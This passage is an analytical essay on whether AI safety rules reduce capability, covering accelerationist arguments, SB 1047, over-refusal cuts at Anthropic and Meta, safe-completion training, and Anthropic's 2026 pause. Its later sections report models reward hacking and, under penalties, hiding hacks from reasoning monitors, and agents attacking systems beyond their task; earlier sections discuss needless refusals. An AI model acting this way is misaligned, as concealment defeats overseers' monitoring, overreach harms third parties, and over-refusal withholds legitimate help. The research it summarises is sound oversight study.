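The investor Marc Andreessen brought similar views to a much larger audience. In June, Andreessen (2023) argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* that companies should build AI as fast and aggressively as they can. He dismissed the fear that AI might decide to kill people as a "category error", because AI is code and has no goals or wishes. He accepted that criminals would misuse AI, but thought the right response was to rely on existing laws and use AI defensively. He thought the greatest danger was that China would win the race.

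Andreessen explained calls for regulation with an old story about Prohibition, in which sincere "Baptists" wanted to ban alcohol and "bootleggers" profited from the ban. In AI, he wrote, the bootleggers are chief executives who would gain from rules that kept out start-ups and open-source competitors. That may be true of some rules, and who benefits from them is a serious concern. But it doesn't show that a rule is unnecessary, since a bootlegger may support a sensible law. Andreessen's own firm, a16z, invests in AI companies, so the same suspicion applies to him.

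Nothing in the June essay resembles Deutsch's argument. Andreessen denies that AI has a mind, so he could not consistently claim that safety rules enslave one. The critic Alan Jacobs noticed a related inconsistency in his notes on the essay. Andreessen describes AI tutors as infinitely patient and compassionate, but calls AI only a computer program when he discusses danger.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October, Andreessen (2023) called the market "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence". This description invites the argument that intelligence needs freedom to explore, so a market, as a form of intelligence, needs freedom from rules. Andreessen also listed Beff Jezos and Deutsch among the movement's "patron saints", and "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names of a campaign against technology.

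This argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Deutsch's thinker needs to be free to consider any idea, including bad ones, and can reject the bad ones before anyone acts on them. In a market, companies test ideas by releasing products to the public, and a dangerous product may hurt people before it fails in the market. So even if Deutsch is right about minds, it does not follow that companies should be free to release whatever they build.

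Andreessen's more substantial argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers as well as prices do. But prices leave out harm to people who are not part of the sale. Suppose a company can earn $10 million by releasing a model a month early, but doing so adds a 1 per cent chance of $5 billion in damage to strangers. The expected damage is $50 million, but this doesn't affect the company's decision unless a court or regulator makes the company pay.

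Andreessen's manifesto also says that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He is right that delay can cause deaths. If AI would save 1,000 lives a day, a 30-day delay would result in 30,000 deaths. But if the same delay lowered the chance of an accident that killed ten million people by one percentage point, it would save 100,000 lives on average. Andreessen counts only the deaths from delay, which is consistent with his belief that the risk of such an accident is imaginary, so his conclusion about speed depends on that belief.

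### Different reasons for openness

Andreessen wanted no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, reached a similar position from different premises and with more qualifications. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he told the US Senate that open models let outside researchers find and fix weaknesses, and that AI would progress "faster, more reliably, and more securely" as a result. He added that not every model can or should be open, and he supported common standards and the voluntary safety commitments that the White House had arranged with AI companies.

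LeCun's reason for expecting faster progress is nearly the reverse of e/acc's. Beff wants many competing variants, whereas LeCun wanted an industry standard so that dozens of companies would not each have to build their own basic model. *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025), a submission to the US government, likewise says that shared foundations save researchers from duplicating work.

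Sharing a basic model could save companies a lot of money. If twelve companies have 100 units of money each and all spend 80 on similar basic models, they have 240 left in total for new ideas. If they share one model that costs 80, they have 1,120 left. But each company would prefer that another pay for the shared model, and if none does, it won't be built.

LeCun gave another reason in a post that the forum thread *Regulate Us!* reproduces. He warned fellow researchers that their talk of catastrophe could lead to a ban on open research and leave a few companies in control of AI. Someone could share that fear and still think that safety rules don't affect how intelligent a model becomes.

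### The dispute over SB 1047

All these arguments came up in the 2024 debate over California's Senate Bill 1047, introduced by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It also covered modified versions if the modification cost at least $10 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for serious harm. They would also have needed a way to switch off the models they directly controlled.

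The bill set its threshold in total operations, rather than operations per second as Hibbard had. A machine running at Hibbard's 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,170 years to reach the bill's 10²⁶. The bill therefore left nearly all research alone, and it did not specify what a model should value. It also provided for a public computing cluster, CalCompute. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, says the cluster would have given researchers and start-ups cheap access to computing. In that respect, the bill would have given many developers more options.

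Opponents objected to the bill for different reasons. In a letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) said it would hinder innovation and investment and weaken American leadership. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported its goals but feared it would harm the open-source community. Fortune (2024) reported that the critics also included LeCun, Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng, and that opponents found the bill's language vague. These objections concern money, law and competition. An investor who expects a lawsuit may well withdraw, but that would not change how intelligent a finished model is.

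The worry about open models had some basis, because a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot switch off the copies. The bill addressed part of this worry by limiting the shutdown requirement to models under the developer's direct control. Liability was harder to resolve, because a cautious company might avoid the risk by not publishing at all.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, defended the bill in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers* (2024). He agreed with Li's call for a "moonshot mentality" and said that such a project needs rigorous safety protocols. He expected the bill to help long-term innovation, partly by encouraging safety research.

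Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) mentions possible harm to innovation, but mainly objects that the bill focused on a model's size instead of its use. It argues that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, and that the bill would give the public a false sense of security. This is partly an argument that the bill was too narrow. Ng nevertheless celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* and thanked LeCun, Li and Andreessen, among others, for helping to defeat the bill.

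A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It took effect in January 2026, and AI systems solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics that year, so the law evidently did not stop progress. But SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have, so this does not show how the vetoed bill would have affected progress.

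### The turn in federal policy

In Washington the accelerationists had more success. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and in July his administration published an AI Action Plan that encouraged open models. On the a16z podcast *The State of American AI Policy*, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) describe this as a move from "pause AI" to "win the AI race". They give China's rapid progress as one reason.

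In a podcast on its "Little Tech Agenda", a16z also argued that AI rules should regulate harmful use and leave model development alone. This would remove the restrictions that could most plausibly affect a model's abilities, such as limits on training. But punishing misuse works only when the culprit can be caught and the damage is small enough to repair, which it would not be if someone released a deadly virus.

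The federal change was a victory for the argument about competition. A government that wants to beat China has a reason to avoid delay even if a slower programme would eventually produce the same machines. It does not have to believe that safety rules make those machines less intelligent. Trump's order against "woke AI", issued in the same month as the Action Plan, itself restricts what models bought by federal agencies can say.

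### Later or less intelligent

A limit on developers may reduce intelligence or only postpone it, depending on the kind of limit. In the table, capability starts at zero and would normally rise by 10 points a year.

| Limit on developers | Capability after 10 years | Time to reach 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 years |
| A pause of one year | 90 | 11 years |
| Research permanently slower by a fifth | 80 | 12.5 years |
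| A permanent ceiling at 70 points | 70 | Never |

Only the ceiling makes AI permanently less intelligent. A pause delays the same systems, even if each advance speeds up the next. If capability doubled every year, a six-month pause would leave it 29 per cent lower on any later date, but AI would still reach each level six months late. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model by at least six weeks is an example of a pause.

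Accelerationists answer that temporary limits tend to become permanent. Andreessen gives the example of nuclear power. President Nixon's Project Independence called for 1,000 nuclear power plants by the year 2000, and the country never built them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the idea that a technology should be held back until people know it is safe. The example shows that a delay can last for decades and cause large losses. But Andreessen also writes that America could build the plants now if it decided to, so by his own account the country never lost the ability.

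If intelligence needs a great deal of computing, a cap on computing is the limit most likely to hold it down. The nearest thing to a test is the American export controls that have restricted Chinese companies' access to the most advanced AI chips since October 2022. Chinese laboratories have kept producing strong general models, some months behind the American leaders, so the controls seem to have delayed progress more than capped it. This is a rough test because the companies could still buy weaker chips, rent computers abroad and learn from other laboratories' published work, and no one knows how well they would have done with unlimited chips. A worldwide limit would leave fewer ways around it.

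The table leaves out how a delay could affect who builds the most capable system and what it does. Developers could use the time to make systems easier to control, and so easier to use in research. Or a less careful rival could use it to catch up, which brings back the racing argument.

### Whether openness speeds progress

People use "open" for at least three things: published software, research and model weights. VentureBeat's *Hugging Face CEO tells US House open source AI is extremely aligned* reports that Clément Delangue, who runs the open-model hosting company Hugging Face, credited today's progress to open science and open source, citing PyTorch as an example. PyTorch is software for building neural networks, and closed laboratories use such tools too. Its success is good evidence for sharing tools, but little evidence for sharing the weights of the most powerful models, which is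 what safety rules would mainly restrict.

The best evidence for open weights comes from research on the models themselves. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* points out that researchers need open source to reproduce one another's results and build on them. Most measurements of the alignment tax support this, because outside teams could retrain Qwen, Llama and Olmo models but not the leading closed ones. A ban on open weights would have prevented much of the work that now shows how to make models safer with little loss of ability.

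Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November 2026, came within a point of the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so the gap between open and closed models at the frontier had almost disappeared on that test. Stronger closed models followed within weeks, so the gap depends on the date as well as the test.

A small gap does not prove that openness made AI advance faster. Moonshot may have done well because of its staff, data or computing power, and it developed the model privately before publishing it. If openness mainly helps followers catch up, it spreads ability without raising the highest level, but LeCun's case depends on the frontier itself moving faster when companies share. A company that expects rivals to copy its model may even spend less on the next one. Better evidence would come from tracing which advances in leading closed models began as outside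 work on open weights.

Releasing a model openly can also lead its developer to restrict it more, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro's training data. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can leave dangerous knowledge in and rely on a filter. People who download an open model can remove its refusals, as Hartford's uncensored models showed, so its developer has more reason to limit what the model learns. Andreessen wants both open release and unrestricted development, but for the most dangerous subjects a careful developer may have to choose between them.

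## What AI companies did about the trade-off

AI companies have repeatedly had to decide how much usefulness, ability or time to give up for safety. Examples include OpenAI's remedy for InstructGPT's performance losses, Moonshot's filtering of hacking material and xAI's instructions to Grok. Since 2023, companies have also made their models refuse less, refrained from penalising what models write while reasoning, and held back finished or planned models. They usually published a reason, but it may leave out commercial or political motives, which outsiders can only infer.

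### Fewer refusals at Anthropic and Meta

In November 2023 programmers shared an exchange in which Anthropic's Claude 2.1 declined to help kill a Python process. XSTest had tested models for this kind of mistake a few months earlier. In March 2024, Anthropic conceded in *Introducing the next generation of Claude* that its earlier models had often refused unnecessarily, in a way that suggested "a lack of contextual understanding". It reported that Claude 3 Opus refused about 9 per cent of XSTest's harmless questions, against roughly 35 per cent for Claude 2.1.

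Anthropic thus blamed the refusals on poor comprehension. A model that cannot tell a request about killing a computer process from one about killing a person must help with both or refuse both, while a more capable model can refuse only the second. On this view, greater ability let Anthropic loosen the constraint, whereas critics of safety rules expect loosening the constraint to increase ability. Claude 3 cannot be used to test the critics' claim, because Anthropic replaced the whole model and changed its refusals at the same time. Complaints about the refusals and measurements of them both preceded the decision to reduce them. Anthropic did not mention competition as a reason, although anyone Claude refused could ask GPT-4 the same question.

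Meta's 2023 paper *Llama 2* reports that as more safety examples were added to the training data, the model's average helpfulness stayed level, but it refused more harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, it wrote that it had "heard the feedback from the developer community" and had made false refusals much rarer. Meta had measured the problem before releasing Llama 2 and released the model anyway, so the complaints probably did more to change its policy than the measurements.

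A year later Meta gave a political reason for reducing refusals further. It said that leading language models had historically leaned left on debated subjects, and reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 per cent of questions on such subjects, down from 7 per cent for Llama 3.3. Meta also compared the new model's political slant with Grok's, which suggests that it was responding to a competitor that advertised itself as less restricted. Meta did not claim in either year that fewer refusals had made Llama more intelligent.

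### OpenAI's "intellectual freedom"

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. In February 2025 OpenAI revised it to endorse "intellectual freedom", meaning that people should be able to explore and debate controversial subjects without arbitrary restrictions. Models would still decline to give detailed instructions for building a bomb. Much as in Hartford's essay, OpenAI's objection to arbitrary restrictions was that they limited users' freedom. The company did not say that avoiding controversial subjects had made its models less capable.

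The revision came about three weeks after President Trump took office, when some of his allies were accusing AI companies of censoring conservatives. TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI tries to 'uncensor' ChatGPT* (2025) that OpenAI denied wanting to appease the new administration and said it had long believed in giving users more control. The timing makes the suspicion reasonable, but part of the policy predates the election. The first Model Spec, from May 2024, already included instructions for models to assume good intentions and not to try to change anyone's mind.

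OpenAI said that its models followed the Spec better than they had the previous May. That result measures compliance with the policy, not whether the policy made the models more useful or more truthful.

### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI made a more technical change with GPT-5 in August 2025. It had previously trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) calls this training brittle when a user's intent is unclear. The problem is common in biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one may help an attacker.

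The new method judges the answer instead of the request. During training, an answer that breaks OpenAI's safety policies loses reward, and more serious breaches lose more. A safe answer earns reward according to how helpful it is, whether it meets the request directly or declines and offers a useful alternative.

In a hypothetical case, 98 of the 100 people who ask a question are honest and two mean harm. A full answer is worth 10 points to each honest person but lets each of the other two do 600 points of damage, for a total of 980 − 1,200 = −220. A refusal scores zero. A general answer without the dangerous details is worth 6 points to each honest person and lets each of the other two do only 20 points of damage, for a total of 588 − 40 = 548. A model that can only comply or refuse should therefore refuse, which gives the 98 honest people nothing. Refusal training had removed the best option,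 so the critics' complaint about lost options is correct in this case. OpenAI's remedy restored that option and kept the safety policy.

The change also made some answers more cautious. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the post that introduced the method, describes a request for the electrical specifications needed to ignite fireworks. The earlier model o3 treated the request as innocent and answered in full. GPT-5 withheld the figures, referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. A licensed professional would have got more from o3. If the full answer in the invented case had allowed no more damage than the general one, it would have scored 940, which is 392 points more than the general answer.

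OpenAI reports that GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, was both safer and more helpful than o3, and that its remaining unsafe answers were less harmful. But the published comparison averages helpfulness over safe answers only, so when o3 gave an honest user a full answer that broke the policy, that answer's usefulness did not count. GPT-5 was also a newer and more capable model, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the training method. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 adds that controlled experiments showed the same improvements.

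OpenAI said it made this decision because refusal training failed on ambiguous questions, so these measured failures are the best-documented cause. Users' annoyance with refusals and competition for business customers may have contributed, but the company did not cite them. It acknowledged the trade-off, noting that a model can be safe by refusing everything, and called improving safety and helpfulness together a core research challenge.

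### Restricted access in 2026

By 2026, companies were relying more on filters and on choosing who could use a model. Anthropic used both methods with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It accepted blocking some harmless work at first so that people in other fields would not have to wait.

Google went further in October, when it at first gave Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected cybersecurity defenders. It promised a broader release "as soon as possible" once it had gathered feedback and improved the guardrails (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). Carbon had the highest score on Artificial Analysis's general index, with 59 to Claude Opus 5.5's 58 and GPT-6 Astra's 57. The restriction cost Google sales and left developers waiting, but it didn't reduce Carbon's ability for those who had access.

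Competition can hardly explain why Google withheld a leading product, although announcing it early let the company claim first place. Withholding it also gave defenders a head start over attackers, a safety benefit that refusal training cannot provide.

### Why companies leave written reasoning alone

Developers could train a reasoning model to keep forbidden ideas out of its written reasoning, just as they train it to keep dangerous instructions out of its answers. OpenAI decided against this when it introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the company explained that people might one day monitor the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating its user, and that this would work only if the model had "freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form".

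The phrase resembles Deutsch's language, but OpenAI wanted the freedom for a different purpose. It hoped to use the text as evidence about the model's behaviour. Training the model to write acceptable thoughts would make that evidence unreliable, because the model would reveal fewer unacceptable thoughts whether or not its behaviour improved. OpenAI did not argue that penalising such thoughts would make o1 worse at mathematics.

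OpenAI also chose to hide the raw reasoning from users, because it did not want to show them text that had received no safety training. It listed competitive advantage among its reasons and accepted that the decision had disadvantages. Rivals could have trained their own models on the text, so competition helps explain why OpenAI hid the reasoning, but not why it didn't penalize the reasoning during training.

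In March 2025 OpenAI published an experiment on the effects of such penalties. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could cheat on, for instance by making a program stop before the tests had run. A second model checked the first model's reasoning for an intention to cheat. It caught about 95 per cent of the cheating, compared with about 60 per cent when it saw only the first model's actions.

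The researchers then reduced the reward whenever the second model found such an intention. With a little of this training, the model cheated less and solved more of the tasks properly. After more training, it went back to cheating but no longer wrote about it. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", which means giving up whatever improvement the penalties could bring so that the reasoning stays informative.

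In this result, light penalties on forbidden thoughts improved the model's work, roughly as Minsky's theory of mental censors would suggest. OpenAI recommended against strong penalties because people would no longer be able to see misbehaviour. Its policy therefore doesn't depend on the argument that forbidding thoughts makes a mind less capable. The company was giving up a possible gain in capability for safety, which is the opposite of removing a safety rule to gain capability.

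Google later found a similar effect by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also fell on the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a reward hack, a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended. The run was small and did not feed into any production model. The main figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

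- Hacking-related language in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent.
- Features of the solutions that suggest hacking rose by 26 per cent.
- The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the number of hacks rose in line with the suspicious features, a rough assumption, it went from 100 to 126. Anyone who judged the model only by its language would have missed this rise, seen a 61 per cent fall in open discussion of shortcuts, and thought that the penalty was working.

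| Hacks | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this assumption, the model mentioned only a tenth fewer hacks, while the hacks it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Hacking-related language fell much more, which suggests that the model also wrote less about the hacks it still mentioned.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the process that applied the penalty. In that run, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The figures do not show that the penalty also caused the additional hacking, because models often find more shortcuts as training continues. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in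 its reasoning.

OpenAI adopted its policy in 2024 based on an argument and measured the effect afterwards. Google's figures support a policy that Google had accidentally breached. Users had little influence on either company, since few of them see the raw reasoning. Even without penalties, the reasoning may be less reliable than it looks. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because no test for it existed yet. A model with that skill might hide a plan without being trained to.

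### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that it would use the delay mainly to protect the new model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment.

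Amodei also called losing six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Accelerationists make this same argument about competition, and Amodei accepted that the loss was real. He did not say that the finished model would be less intelligent. Better alignment might lower or raise its scores, and Anthropic published no estimate of either effect.

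Besides the delay, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the pause will last until the company's filters against misuse improve, and that some launches had already been delayed. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models, and was moving more than 100 others.

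The transfers may slow capability progress more than the delay does. Pretraining can resume in January with the same plans, but a senior researcher who works on security for a year has less time to improve models. However, staff who work on alignment may discover something that makes models more useful, so the net effect is hard to predict.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Constantin notes that a few weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

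### Why Anthropic slowed down

Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if this incident had happened to it.

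OpenAI had responded to the same episode with its own pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading supporter of faster AI development, said the breach forced the company to stop training models. Anthropic, by contrast, described its pause as a precaution.

Outsiders have suggested other motives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption. The company has not confirmed the rumours, and some experts think they are overblown. Anthropic was also under pressure from people who had once supported it. Several safety researchers had broken with the company, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day it went public, and a coalition organised by the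 Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. This pressure may have affected the decision itself or only the timing of the announcement.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished a round of pretraining and be moving on to fine-tuning, as it would have done anyway. If so, the announced delay would change little about the company's plans. Another reader replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover to race ahead. A third counted the transfer of researchers to safety work among several sacrifices the company was making. Outsiders cannot tell whether the delay was already planned without seeing the original schedule. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar complaint about temporary changes of pace that Anthropic announced around the start of September.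 He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

Competition gave Anthropic a reason not to delay. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. User complaints would also have favoured earlier releases. Neither explains the decision to delay, unless Anthropic expected a reputation for caution to win more business than the delay would lose.

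### How six weeks become a few days

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated how much these measures would slow progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this estimate should be slightly higher. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

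A simplified calculation, which leaves out most of the forecasters' model, shows why a delay can set research back by much less than its own length. If the new model would have made research 6 per cent faster, six weeks of research without it achieve what would have taken about 39.6 days with it. The delay sets research back by only about 2.4 days, because the old model still does most of what the new one would have done. If the new model would have made research 50 per cent faster, the same delay would set research back by two weeks. Delays therefore matter more as AI takes over more of the research.

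Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to make separate estimates.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
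| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

The estimates depend on the same forecasting model, so they do not independently confirm one another. The figures for the 14-day wait also assume it remains in force throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

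Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two would allow developers to reduce the risk greatly. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain that much time. Also in September, Olle Häggström compared AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first proposal to slowing down to 50. Häggström, who wants the car to stop, says in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have written 85 instead of 50.

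These criticisms are also a problem for the claim that safety cripples intelligence. If the forecasters are right, the most conspicuous sacrifice that a leading company has made for safety will delay capability by less than a week. By the same figures, the delay itself adds very little safety, apart from whatever Anthropic does with the six weeks.

### Safety as a selling point

Companies have also claimed that safety work improves their models or helps sell them. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI called it "a false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, arguing that the two are correlated and that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. But safety research can benefit from a capable model without making that model more capable. OpenAI also wrote that safety progress should increase relative to capability progress, so it evidently thought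 the two could progress at different rates.

Amodei's version is mainly commercial. In September he wrote that Anthropic had tried to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed in the market. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how he expects this approach to spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

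The mechanism is plausible, though Amodei offers his own experience and no figures. It also applies only to safety work that outsiders can see. A company may attract recruits by publishing a safety policy, but not by quietly fixing a weakness before anyone notices. Amodei adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. A reputation for care could still benefit a company overall over many years, but he plainly doesn't believe that every safety measure does.

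Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the November announcement. Investors may have welcomed the caution, or thought six weeks too short to matter. One morning's trading isn't enough to tell which, and share prices reflect expected profit rather than a model's ability.

The evidence that safety work improves a product is strongest when that work trains a model to identify what people want. InstructGPT's users preferred its answers, and safe completions gave people with ambiguous questions something better than a refusal. A filter that blocks most of biology gives a biologist no such benefit. Companies that say safety and usefulness advance together are usually describing training, while the drawbacks they admit to come mostly from filters, restricted access and delays.

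Competition can also lead companies to lower their safety standards. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Amodei wants the law to remove this pressure by imposing the same limits on everyone. He proposes that Congress first require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period on its own.
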